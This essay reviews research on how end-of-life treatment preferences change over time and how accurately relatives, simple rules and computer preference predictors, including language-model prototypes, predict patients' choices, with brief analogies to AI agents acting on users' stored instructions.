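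Fluctuation is easiest to see when patients are questioned often. In *Will to live in the terminally ill*, Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999) asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to mark their will to live on a 100 mm line twice a day. A patient's typical change was under 10 mm, whether the ratings were 12 hours or 30 days apart, but each patient's largest change averaged 33 mm over 12 hours and 68 mm over 30 days. These are extremes, and someone who makes dozens of ratings will have at least one odd day, but a third of the scale in half a day is still a large swing. Will to live is not a treatment preference, but it is hard to believe that a patient would answer questions about ventilators the same way before and after such a swing.

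The same ratings also show slower trends. According to Psychiatric News, Tataryn and Chochinov later fitted a trajectory to each patient and found that 58 percent kept a high will to live throughout, 18 percent lost it and 10 percent gained it. Most of the others stayed at a moderate level. *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* (Julião, Antunes and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 107 palliative care inpatients in Portugal and Spain, 22 percent lost will to live over 30 days of daily ratings and only 3 percent gained it. In both studies about three-quarters of patients had no clear trend, but a single rating from one of these patients could still be far from their usual level.

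A study of frail older people recovering from an acute illness illustrates how noise can look like a change in preferences. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, Etkind and colleagues asked them three times over 24 weeks to rate the importance of six aims, such as staying independent, being comfortable and extending life, and to say which mattered most. The importance ratings were stable in 61 to 86 percent of cases, but the aim they put first was unstable in 82 percent. Most people rated five of the six aims as important every time, so picking one often meant choosing between near-equals, and a trivial shift could reverse the order. Some of the 82 percent surely did change their priorities, but the format of the question probably accounts for much of the figure.

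In *The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019) asked 104 patients, whose oncologists expected them to live six months at most, to choose between extending life as much as possible and relieving pain as much as possible. They repeated the question monthly for up to three months. After one month, 19 percent had changed their choice, and by the end 33 patients (32 percent) had changed it at least once. One patient chose pain relief, then longer life, then pain relief, then longer life again.

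Two simple assumptions both come close to that total. If every monthly answer had the same 19 percent chance of differing from the last, about 37 patients would have changed at least once, given how many stayed in the study each month. If no patient's underlying wish ever changed and about 11 percent of answers came out wrong, the number would be about 31. The true figure of 33 lies between them. Retest agreement, which is how often a person gives the same answer to the same question a second time, therefore says little by itself about whether anybody changed their mind. (It also limits how accurate another person's prediction of a patient's answers can appear.)

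Similar caution applies to the most striking result in the recent literature. Malhotra, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Instability in End-of-Life Care Preference Among Heart Failure Patients*, interviewed 200 patients in Singapore every four months for up to two years, and 64 percent changed their preferred type of care at least once. If every patient had completed every interview, a 16 percent chance of changing their answer from one interview to the next would have been enough to produce this figure. The changes went in both directions. By the last interview, a form recording patients' first answers would have been wrong for some of them, but for far fewer than 64 percent if many had switched back.

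### What makes people change

The evidence on whether changes in health lead to changes in treatment preferences is mixed. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, followed 5,646 older Americans who had reported more than once whether their living will asked to limit treatment. About 700 of them changed their answer over eight years. People whose pain had worsened had nearly four times the odds of switching to limited care, and lower odds of switching away from it. But Auriemma and colleagues reviewed nine studies and found no consistent relationship between changes in health and changes in preferences. In the newer review, one study found that patients with poor well-being changed their preferred place of death more often, and another found that they changed it less often. Neither age nor sex predicted change in any of the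 several studies that tested them.

Mood has a clearer influence, at least from day to day. The main predictors of will to live in Chochinov's patients were depression, anxiety, breathlessness and general well-being, and their relative importance shifted as death approached. Murali and colleagues found one study in which patients who felt hopeless shifted towards favouring quality of life over length of life, and another in which distressed patients were more likely to change their minds about where they wanted to die, some towards home and some towards an institution. Doctors can treat depression and breathlessness, so a patient who refuses care while suffering from either might change their mind after treatment for it.

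Patients' preferences also change as they learn what is wrong with them. In the Singapore trial, patients who understood their prognosis had about half the odds of preferring aggressive care. In Jabbarian's study, 29 percent of the patients who didn't describe themselves as terminally ill changed their preference within a month, compared with 13 percent of those who did, though the difference was only just statistically significant. A patient who chooses life-extending treatment because she expects to recover may reverse that choice when a doctor corrects her expectation, even if her values haven't changed. Conversation can also affect preferences. Singapore patients who talked to their surrogates about care had higher odds of changing their preference from aggressive to less aggressive care.

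Preferences can also change through adaptation. People often get used to a condition they expected to find unbearable, and they are bad at predicting this. Duke-NUS compares the mistake to buying too much food for the week when shopping hungry, an example of projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's future feelings will resemble one's present ones. In Lockhart's study, between a quarter and a third of the people who first rated a severe condition as worse than death later rated it as better than death. They were only imagining these conditions, so the study shows that such forecasts are unstable but doesn't show adaptation itself. Julião and colleagues found a stronger will to live among patients diagnosed more than 15 years earlier. This may reflect adaptation, but it may also be that people with a strong will to live survive longer.

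Events in other people's lives can also affect treatment preferences. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 86 percent of 85 older people in Granada had the same preferences after 18 months. Additional illness and the death of a relative affected preferences, but a hospital stay did not.

### Forgetting that one has changed

The most reassuring figures come from people who already have directives. In *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018) surveyed several thousand Dutch directive holders every 18 months over six years. Whenever respondents reported a life event, such as a change in health, a bereavement or a new grandchild, they were asked whether it had changed their preferences. About 97 percent said their wishes had stayed the same or grown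 stronger.

This is weaker evidence for stability than it looks, because the researchers never compared an old answer with a new one. They relied on people to notice and remember their own changes of mind, and people are poor at that. In *False memories for end-of-life decisions*, Sharman, Garry and colleagues (2008) asked older adults which life-sustaining treatments they would want if seriously ill. About a year later, they asked again, then asked the participants to recall their original decisions. For about three-quarters of the decisions that had changed, people wrongly remembered having wanted the same thing all along. Their chosen surrogates made this mistake even more often.

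The same problem may be present in the Dutch figures. Only 1 to 2 percent of the members of one right-to-die association said after a life event that their preferences had changed, but 6 to 10 percent had altered a directive or written a new one in the same period. Some were probably adding a form or tidying the wording. The members also had unusually firm views, in a country where about 7 percent of the population has a directive, so their preferences were probably steadier than most people's.

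A system that relies on people to correct their own records works less well when they misremember what they used to want. A woman who believes she has always felt as she does today has no reason to check her old form. Likewise, an AI agent's user who misremembers an instruction from two years ago has no reason to check it. If the agent asks "Is this still right?" without showing the instruction, the user may confirm something they no longer want.

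### A simple model of how long a record lasts

Suppose a person has two options, such as accepting or refusing a ventilator, and switches between them at random at a rate *r* per year, the same in both directions. Her record is correct on the day she makes it. After one switch it is wrong, and after a second it is right again, so it matches her present wish whenever the number of switches is even. For switches that occur independently at a constant rate, the probability of an even number after *t* years is

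(1 + exp(−2rt)) / 2

| Age of record | r = 0.05 | r = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 87% |
| 2 years | 91% | 77% |
| 5 years | 80% | 61% |
| 10 years | 68% | 52% |

The rates are illustrative rather than measured. The curve falls towards 50 percent because, in this model, a very old record is as accurate as a coin toss.

A constant rate of change is a reasonable starting assumption, because the physicians' chances of moving between classes didn't vary over 12 years. It is less plausible that everyone changes at the same rate. If most people keep their preferences and a minority keep switching, agreement between recorded and current preferences drops early and then levels off, so a rate taken from a short study would make old records look less accurate than they are.

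Switching is also unlikely to be equally common in both directions. *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compared the answers that about 600 older Americans gave, six years apart, when asked whether they would accept life-prolonging treatment if they were at the end of life with severe disability, or in severe pain. For disability, 86 percent gave the same answer both times, and for pain, 76 percent did. With these figures, the formula gives rates of only 0.03 and 0.05.

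Those rates are too flattering, because most people refused. In the wider survey only about 16 percent would accept treatment with severe disability and 27 percent in severe pain. With answers that lopsided, 73 and 60 percent of pairs would match even if the two surveys had nothing to do with each other. A version of the model with separate rates for each direction fits better. It implies that people who would refuse treatment switched at 2 to 4 percent a year, and people who would accept it at about 11 percent. This agrees with Auriemma and colleagues, who found that wishes to forgo treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it. (Murali and colleagues did find one small study of leukaemia patients that pointed the other way.)

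The estimate for the woman with pneumonia depends heavily on which rates are used. With rates of 0.15 in both directions, the refusal she made ten years ago has a 52 percent chance of matching what she would say now. With the rates from the national survey, the chance is between 79 and 89 percent. Both figures are only the chance that she would answer the old question the same way, and her doctors may be facing a different question.

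### Review after events, or expiry by age

The evidence doesn't suggest a good expiry date for stored preferences. In Jabbarian's study, 19 percent of patients gave a different answer after one month, while 14 percent did after 18 months in Granada and 14 to 24 percent did after six years in the American survey. A record's age alone is therefore a poor guide to whether it still holds, though the studies asked different people different questions and so don't show that wishes become steadier with time. In *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) mapped 40 studies of older people and said it is still unclear how often doctors and patients should review a plan. Few of the 40 studies covered people over 80, who are among the most likely to need a plan.

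Letting stored preferences expire also discards useful information. In most studies that asked people twice, most preferences were the same the second time. Some people who changed their minds later returned to their original preference. When a patient can no longer speak, an old refusal with an 80 percent chance of still reflecting the patient's wishes is much better than no record.

Reviewing a record after an event makes better use of what researchers know about why preferences change than reviewing it by date. A new diagnosis, worsening pain, a corrected prognosis or a bereavement each gives a doctor reason to think a person's preferences may have changed, and something specific to ask about. The evidence is mixed, since some studies found no effect of illness or life events. An occasional check by date is still useful because hospitals won't hear about every event. A husband's death,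 for example, may never appear in his wife's medical record. Mood can also shift a lot within a day, so a doctor who hears a surprising answer from a distressed patient should ask again before rewriting the form, if the decision can wait.

The Lisbon traveller's rule about cheap fares is two years old. It would still apply to this trip if instructions expired after three years. A one-year limit would have removed it in time, but would also have removed his preference for aisle seats and every other instruction he gave that month. His back surgery and his employer's decision to pay are both reasons to ask him about fares, but only the surgery might be a reason to ask about aisle seats.

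## How accurately relatives predict a patient's choices

The daughter of the woman with pneumonia is sure what her mother meant by the line about ventilators. Under substituted judgment, she has the harder task of predicting what her mother would choose today, given a week on a ventilator and a good chance of going home. Researchers have a standard way to test how well relatives make such predictions.

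To test relatives' predictions, researchers describe an illness and a treatment to a patient who can still make decisions, and ask whether she would want the treatment. They then give a relative the same description separately and ask them to predict her answer. Shalowitz and colleagues quote a typical scenario, in which a major stroke has left the patient in a coma, on a ventilator and unlikely to wake, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops. The scenarios are hypothetical because a patient who is actually in a coma can't say whether the prediction is right.

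In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 predictions. Surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. If every question had two options, guessing at random would be right 50 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than relatives who had the role by law, and pairs who had discussed the patient's preferences did no better than pairs who hadn't. Doctors did worse than relatives in several studies.

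Relatives find some choices much easier to predict than others. When Shalowitz and colleagues reused some of the same scenarios a year later, surrogates were right 78 percent of the time. The researchers suspect these scenarios were easier because many dealt with the patient's current health, or with things the public knows about, such as coma and CPR. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* describes another review that also found better predictions in extreme scenarios. The daughter probably has one of the harder questions, because a week on a ventilator for a treatable pneumonia is not extreme.

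A later review of 25 studies, *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making* (Spalding, 2021), reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. It found that the studies generally agreed on how poorly surrogates predict patients' choices, but that their methods were inconsistent and their results might not apply widely. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that relatives could do worse in real decisions than in the experiments, because they are frightened, grieving and trying to follow unfamiliar medical facts.

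### Predictions about dementia

Dementia is the condition that most predictably leaves patients needing a surrogate. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024) found 26 articles that measured how well surrogates know a patient's wishes for care when living with dementia or a similar impairment. The median accuracy was 71 percent, and half of the reported figures lay between 64 and 75 percent. The highest figure, 100 percent, came from a group of eight patient-surrogate pairs.

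Accuracy varied widely among the studies in the review. In one with 235 pairs, surrogates were right 71 percent of the time about severe dementia but only 36 percent about stroke. In another, with 60 pairs, they averaged 39 percent across scenarios. In a study of 2,750 pairs, accuracy was 87 percent for cognitive impairment and 74 percent for severe pain. So choices about dementia aren't always harder to predict than choices about other conditions, and the wording and the number of options may matter as much as the illness.

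Some of these studies asked people without dementia to imagine having it. Others asked people who already had it about their everyday care. In those studies, relatives could usually tell what mattered to the person, but when they misjudged how much it mattered, they mostly underestimated it. In a study of 228 pairs, the values they underrated included not being a burden, having a say in who helps with care, and taking part in social activities. A study that followed nearly 200 pairs found that their agreement declined slightly each year as the disease progressed.

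### Whether a directive or a conversation helps

If relatives predict badly because they know too little, telling them more should help. *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001) tested this with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen, 62 percent of them spouses and 29 percent children. The researchers randomly assigned each pair to one of five groups. In the control group, surrogates predicted the patient's wishes about four life-sustaining treatments in nine illnesses without help. In the other four groups, surrogates first read a directive the patient had completed. Two of these groups used a directive that listed choices for particular scenarios, and two used one that described the patient's values. For each type of directive, the pairs in one group also discussed it, and those in the other didn't.

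None of the four versions significantly improved accuracy for any illness or treatment. This reflects poorly on written directives as well as on surrogates, because every surrogate in the four groups had read the document. Hospitals often fail to get it to the person making the decision.

Smaller studies have linked discussion to more accurate predictions. Clayton and colleagues cite one of 50 patient-surrogate pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with 29 percent higher accuracy, and one of 300 pairs in which surrogates had nearly twice the odds of predicting correctly if the patient had talked to them in detail about end-of-life care. But the researchers didn't decide who talked, and families that talk may differ in other ways. In the first study, not attending church was associated with an even larger gain in accuracy than discussion was. In the second, surrogates who had experience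 of life-sustaining treatment had less than half the odds of being right, which is hard to explain if knowledge improves predictions. In a survey of 2,750 pairs, surrogates who had discussed care with the patient were less likely to say they were uncertain but no less likely to be wrong.

Contrary to Ditto's result, two small experiments found that predictions were more accurate when video was used. In one, all eight surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with two of the six who heard a verbal description. The question had only three options. The other experiment involved 36 nursing home residents and tested video recordings of residents stating their preferences. Relatives and staff scored 58 and 66 percent in the two groups that received the intervention, compared with 43 percent in the control group.

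Ditto's trial is the best evidence on the effect of one organised conversation, but it is weaker evidence on the effect of years of ordinary talk. Clayton and colleagues also describe interviews with 23 people caring for someone with dementia, who said they had learned the person's wishes through many everyday conversations, long before there was a form to fill in. They may have been right, though nobody checked their knowledge against the person's own answers. If they were, the pairs in Ditto's trial may already have learned most of what they could from talking, which could be why one more session added little.

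### Projecting one's own wishes

The most common explanation for the errors is projection, in which surrogates assume the patient wants what they would want themselves. In two studies reported in *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, Fagerlin and colleagues (2001) asked 60 students to predict a parent's wishes and 361 surrogates to predict those of an elderly outpatient. The surrogates also said what they would want for themselves. Their predictions were closer to their own wishes than to those of the parent or patient.

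Projection isn't foolish. If most people want the same thing, a surrogate's own wish is a decent guess at anybody's. Fagerlin and colleagues found that surrogates who predicted what they would want themselves were right more often than those who predicted the opposite. Suppose 80 percent of people would refuse some treatment. A relative who simply gives her own answer, and whose wishes have nothing to do with the patient's, will still match the patient whenever both would refuse or both would accept:

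0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

She would score exactly 68 percent, the average in the 2006 review, only because of the numbers chosen here. But the example shows that a surrogate could reach that average without knowing anything about the particular patient.

Surrogates may also project what they want *for* the patient, which can differ from what they would want for themselves. Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, looked only at wrong predictions about seriously ill hospital patients. When surrogates were wrong about whether the patient preferred longer life or pain relief, 88.4 percent of the errors matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient, compared with 62.5 percent of errors about CPR. The CPR figure is weaker evidence of projection than it seems, because with only two options, about half the errors might match even if surrogates' own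 wishes had no influence on their predictions.

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, measured people's predictions of their partner's choices separately from the decisions they made on their partner's behalf. They recruited 153 British adults in relationships and described two life-threatening illnesses. The patient would die without treatment. With treatment, the patient would either recover or survive in a impaired state, which was being bedbound in one scenario and permanently unaware in the other. The chance of recovery fell in steps from 90 to 10 percent, and participants said at each step whether they would accept treatment. They answered first for themselves, then on their partner's behalf, and then as a prediction of what their partner would choose.

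On average, people predicted that their partner would need about the same chance of recovery to accept treatment as they would themselves. But when deciding for their partner, they accepted treatment at a chance about 7 percentage points lower than they required for themselves, and about 5 points lower than they thought their partner would require. So they chose more treatment for their partner than they believed their partner wanted. Batteux and colleagues questioned only one member of each couple, so they could not check how accurate the predictions were.

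The predictions influenced the decisions more strongly than people's own choices did. Older participants and those in longer relationships kept closer to what they predicted. In interviews for a related study, *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates said they believed in following their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. This is easy to sympathise with, because choosing a treatment that might fail is a different kind of mistake from choosing a partner's death.

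A survey of mainly white, educated American women found that 78 percent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Some of what the experiments count as error may therefore come from surrogates choosing what they think is best for the patient instead of predicting what the patient would choose. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014), a chapter listed by the American Bar Foundation, compares the standard experiment to the *Newlywed Game*, a television show in which couples guess each other's answers. It argues that researchers' preoccupation with correct guesses has kept them from studying how surrogates decide. The criticism is reasonable, and patients themselves may care about more than accuracy, but a surrogate who wants to follow the patient's wishes still has to know what they are.

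### Confidence and accuracy

Patients and relatives both expect surrogates to predict a patient's choices much more accurately than they do. In *Substituted judgment* (1991), an early study of chronically ill elderly patients, 87 percent of the patients expected their family member to represent their wishes about resuscitation accurately. Agreement ranged from 59 to 88 percent across scenarios, counting doctors as well as relatives. Only 16 percent of the patients had ever discussed the subject with the family member.

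In a Yale study, patients rated severe physical disability, severe cognitive disability and severe pain as acceptable or unacceptable results of treatment. Yale Daily News' *Surrogates overly confident of patients treatment preferences* (2018) reports that 75 percent of surrogates were extremely confident that they knew the patient's views well enough, but only 21 percent knew all three ratings. Knowing all three is a demanding test, since someone who was right about each one 59 percent of the time, independently, would get all three right 21 percent of the time. Still, 59 percent accuracy is lower than "extremely confident" suggests.

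Relatives who feel more confident predict slightly better. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over with those of their partners. More than 80 percent thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. On average, respondents correctly identified 1.9 of three treatment preferences, and those who felt they knew their partner's wishes "very well" scored about half a point higher than those who said they knew them badly or not at all. Respondents did worse on broader questions, such as how important it was to their partner to choose where to die, which 42 percent got wrong even on a generous scoring. Some couples may have filled in the questionnaire together, which would have inflated the scores.

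Surrogates' certainty also falls when a question gets harder, but not nearly enough. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in a second paper called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 emergency patients who had not had a stroke, along with the relatives or friends who came with them. They asked each pair about four choices after an imagined stroke, each between a standard clot-dissolving drug and a different alternative.

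| Alternative to the drug | Surrogates right | Surrogates' average certainty, out of 10 | Patients giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 96% | 8.4 | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 8.0 | 90.5% |
| An ordinary randomised trial | 74% | 7.8 | 78.5% |
| A trial that shifts patients towards the better treatment as results arrive | 49% | 7.5 | 58% |

Accuracy fell by 47 percentage points from the first question to the last, to the level of a coin toss, while certainty fell by less than one point out of ten. Conversation could widen the gap between certainty and accuracy. In Ditto's trial, discussion did not change accuracy, but if the patient had no directive before the study, it left pairs more comfortable and surrogates seemed to understand the patient better. In Batteux's, people who had talked with their partner felt they knew the partner's wishes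 better, and people who felt this were more confident. But neither talking nor feeling that they knew the partner's wishes made them more likely to decide as they predicted the partner would. The daughter's certainty about what her mother meant is therefore some evidence, but much weaker than it feels to her. A doctor would learn more by asking her what her mother said and when.

### Guessing the commonest answer

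The last column of the table shows the score for always giving the most common answer, regardless of the patient. This strategy would have beaten the surrogates on all four questions. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody could be sure of the most common answer in advance, especially on the last question. But it is hardly surprising that most people wanted the standard drug on the first three.

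Surrogates should have an advantage when a patient's wishes are unusual, because guessing the most common answer is always wrong for those patients. Across the first three questions, patients preferred the less common option 67 times, and surrogates predicted this 12 times. They also attributed an unusual wish to 31 patients who didn't have one, so on balance their knowledge of the individual made them less accurate than if they had always guessed the more common option. It would be more accurate to say that choices about standard treatments are easy to predict than to conclude, as Bryant and colleagues do, that surrogates predict them well.

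Other studies have also found that surrogates predict no better than a rule based on the most common answer. In *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) used the 401 pairs from Ditto's trial and found surrogates no more accurate than a rule that predicted the most common preference. In *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002) followed patients and surrogates for two years. A model that used the most common answers from the start of the study predicted patients' later preferences better than surrogates who were questioned at that later time. The most common answers had shifted somewhat towards refusing treatment, so the rule needs occasional updating.

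Shalowitz and colleagues tried a rule that needs no survey of the patients at all. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise don't. The rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and surrogates 78.4 percent on the same scenarios. (Computer models that add details about the individual patient try to improve on this.)

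In the study of Swiss couples, 94.6 percent of participants said they would forgo all life-prolonging measures if they were unlikely ever to regain capacity, but only 81.3 percent correctly identified their partner's answer. About 10 percent said they had no idea, and 8.4 percent got it wrong.

An AI agent's accuracy figure also means little without a similar baseline, such as the agent in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment that knew nothing about its user.

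### The patient's own answers as a limit

A stronger defense of surrogates is that patients are not always consistent themselves. The psychiatrist and bioethicist Scott Kim argued in 2014 that people's own answers to such questions are only 60 to 80 percent reliable, so it makes little sense to measure surrogates against a perfect score.

One can estimate how much difference this makes. Suppose each patient has a settled preference between two options, and each answer she gives reports it correctly with probability *q*. She gives the same answer twice if both answers are right or both are wrong, so retest agreement is

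q² + (1 − q)²

If retest agreement is 70 percent, *q* is about 82 percent. A surrogate who knew every patient's settled preference would then match only about 82 percent of patients' answers, because the other 18 percent misreport the preference.

Now suppose a surrogate identifies the settled preference with probability *a*. The surrogate's prediction matches the patient's answer if both are right about the preference or both are wrong, so measured accuracy is

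aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

Setting this to 68 percent, with *q* at 82 percent, gives a true accuracy of about 78 percent. The result depends heavily on the figure for retest agreement:

| Retest agreement | Best possible score | True accuracy if the measured figure is 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 90% |
| 70% | 82% | 78% |
| 80% | 89% | 73% |
| 90% | 95% | 70% |

Surrogates look excellent at the lower end of Kim's range and only slightly better than before at the upper end. The upper end is probably closer to the truth, because the calculation needs a measure of noise alone and retest figures include some real changes of mind. Using the 81 percent agreement after one month among Jabbarian's cancer patients, the calculation gives a true accuracy of about 73 percent.

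The calculation also assumes, not quite correctly, that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. Someone who misunderstands a question may misunderstand it again, which makes her answers look more reliable than they are. A confusing description can mislead patient and relative in the same way, so they agree because they made the same mistake. Wishes to refuse treatment tend to be steadier than wishes to accept it, which suggests that errors are more common among people who would accept. Many of the original questions also had more than two possible answers.

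Correcting for noise in patients' answers also does not help relatives outperform a rule that always predicts the most common answer, because the noise lowers both scores by the same formula. If a relative and the rule both score 68 percent, both correctly predict 78 percent of settled preferences.

Inconsistency in patients' own answers narrows the gap between a relative and a form. If patients give the same answer on retest 70 percent of the time, a patient who ticks a box once has an 82 percent chance of recording her settled preference, and her relative has a 78 percent chance of guessing it. The 82 percent excludes any later change of mind. The form's small lead also depends on it covering the situation she is now in, which the pneumonia patient's form didn't.

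Developers who test an agent's predictions against users' answers should ask some of the questions twice. If users repeat only 70 percent of their answers to two-option questions, an agent that scores 80 percent correctly predicts about 97 percent of their settled preferences, and most of its errors come from users answering inconsistently.

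## Predicting a patient's choices by computer

A rule that predicts the most common choice for every patient is about as accurate as a relative, but it is wrong about everyone whose wishes are unusual. Preference predictors, computer models that estimate which treatment a patient would choose, are meant to be more accurate for those patients. Bioethicists have proposed two main designs. One compares the patient with people who resemble her, and the other learns from what she has written and chosen.

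### A predictor built from a survey

Annette Rid and David Wendler published the first full design in 2014 and called it the Patient Preference Predictor. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe how it would work:

1. Researchers survey a large sample of the public. They record people's age, sex, education, religion and similar facts, along with their health, values and relevant experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various imagined illnesses.
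2. A statistical model learns how the treatment choices vary with everything else.
3. When a patient loses capacity, doctors enter her characteristics and the decision she faces.
4. The model returns the probability that she would want the treatment.

Personal details improve a yes-or-no prediction less often than one might expect. Suppose 85 percent of older people and 55 percent of younger people would refuse some treatment, and the two groups are the same size. Most people in both groups refuse, so the model predicts refusal for everybody and is right 70 percent of the time, exactly as if it had ignored age. If the figures were 95 and 45 percent, it would predict acceptance for the younger group and be right 75 percent of the time. The best accuracy such a model can reach is

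Σ w₉ · max(p₉, 1 − p₉)

where w₉ is the share of patients who belong to group g and p₉ is the proportion of that group who would accept. A characteristic raises accuracy only if it picks out a group whose majority differs from everyone else's. It can still be useful when it doesn't, because the family of a younger patient would learn that the prediction is little better than a guess.

Rid and Wendler considered three ways to use the prediction. It could only inform the discussion, serve as a weak default that doctors follow unless the surrogate objects, or serve as a strong default that they set aside only for a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. Wendler described something like the weak default to Kusterbeck. A doctor would tell the surrogate that the tool predicts the patient would refuse dialysis, and that the team plans to follow the prediction unless the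 surrogate has reason to believe otherwise. A surrogate who had talked to the patient about dialysis could still direct the treatment.

### A predictor built from one person's records

Critics objected that the survey design uses the wrong kind of evidence, because it relies on other people's values and reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024, with Rid and Wendler among the co-authors) responded with a design usually called P4. Its example is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey might show that most young women like her would want it to stop, while her own writing might suggest that she would want it to continue.

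The personalised predictor starts with an ordinary large language model. With the patient's earlier permission, or failing that her surrogate's, developers collect text by or about her, such as emails, social media posts and health records. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on this text so that its output reflects her writing. They can give some material more influence by training on it more times, for example favouring medical questionnaires over shopping history. They would leave out anything she had asked them to exclude, such as posts more than a decade old.

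Doctors would then describe the situation to the model. It would estimate which treatment she would choose, how she would want the decision made (including how much say her family should have), and how strong and certain these preferences are.

Emails and posts are only one possible input. People could answer questions about hypothetical treatments while they are still well, or play a game that makes them trade one thing they value against another. Relatives could answer questions after the patient loses capacity. Developers could also combine the two designs by starting with a model already trained on survey data.

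### Tests on real and simulated patients

The first working prototype came partly from two critics of the personalised design, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had doubted that a language model could overcome its inconsistency any time soon. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used other machine-learning methods to predict whether 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. They built one model from demographic data, one from data that a health record would probably contain, and one with richer information about individual preferences. They repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest.

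The best model was 70.6 percent accurate, and all three models, even the demographic one, did better than the participants' partners. That comparison is more informative than comparing 70.6 percent with the 68 percent average for surrogates, which comes from different questions. But it covers a single decision, and beating the partners means little if always guessing the most common answer would beat them too. If 65 percent of the participants wanted CPR, for example, using information about them would have made the best model less than six points more accurate than predicting CPR for everyone.

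In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether a language model can learn from a small number of a person's choices. They used 50 simulated patients, generated from a survey of people with a history of cancer. Each simulated patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. The researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-4 28 of these choices, and it predicted the other 20 with 70.5 percent accuracy. When they varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53 percent with five, little better than chance, to 64 percent with ten and then levelled off.

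Their follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), gave GPT-4 an easier task. It simulated 605 kidney patients, each choosing six times between two donor kidneys that differed in how long they would work well, how long they would work poorly and how long the patient would wait. GPT-4 predicted 75.5 percent of the held-out choices after seeing one other choice by the same patient, and 80.0 percent after seeing five. A single choice reveals little about a patient, so most of that accuracy probably came from preferences that nearly all the patients shared, such as wanting a kidney that lasts.

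The simulation also limits what any predictor could score. In a standard model of this type, each patient gives a fixed weight to each feature of a kidney. Adding up the weighted features gives kidney A a value V_A and kidney B a value V_B, and the patient chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

If the values differ by 3, she picks the better kidney 95 percent of the time, and if they differ by 0.5, only 62 percent. Even a predictor that knew her weights exactly couldn't predict her choices more accurately than that. This fits the earlier study, where GPT-4 did better on questions whose options differed more. But simulated patients are more consistent than real ones, because a bad night or a new prognosis never changes their weights.

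*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found a much less encouraging result when it tested whether language models could predict which of two strangers a real person would give a donated kidney to. Giving the models 20 of the person's earlier decisions produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples predicted 82 percent of the person's other decisions, so the examples contained information that the language models failed to use. Choosing between strangers isn't the same as choosing one's own treatment, but a developer could easily run the same check on any agent.

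In August 2026, Thiha and colleagues reported a direct comparison of a model and surrogates for 12 patients. The model, trained on each patient's answers to dilemmas, correctly predicted 81.7 percent of the patient's choices, while the surrogates alone correctly predicted 55.0 percent.

| Test | Whose choices | What the model knew about each person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and colleagues | 1,811 Swiss survey participants | Demographic, clinical or richer personal data | Up to 70.6% |
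| Cheng and colleagues, cancer | 50 simulated patients | 28 earlier choices | 70.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues, kidneys | 605 simulated patients | Five earlier choices | 80.0% |
| *Who Gets the Kidney?* | People allocating a kidney to strangers | 20 earlier decisions (small neural network) | 82.4% |
| Thiha and colleagues | 12 patients | Answers to dilemmas | 81.7% |

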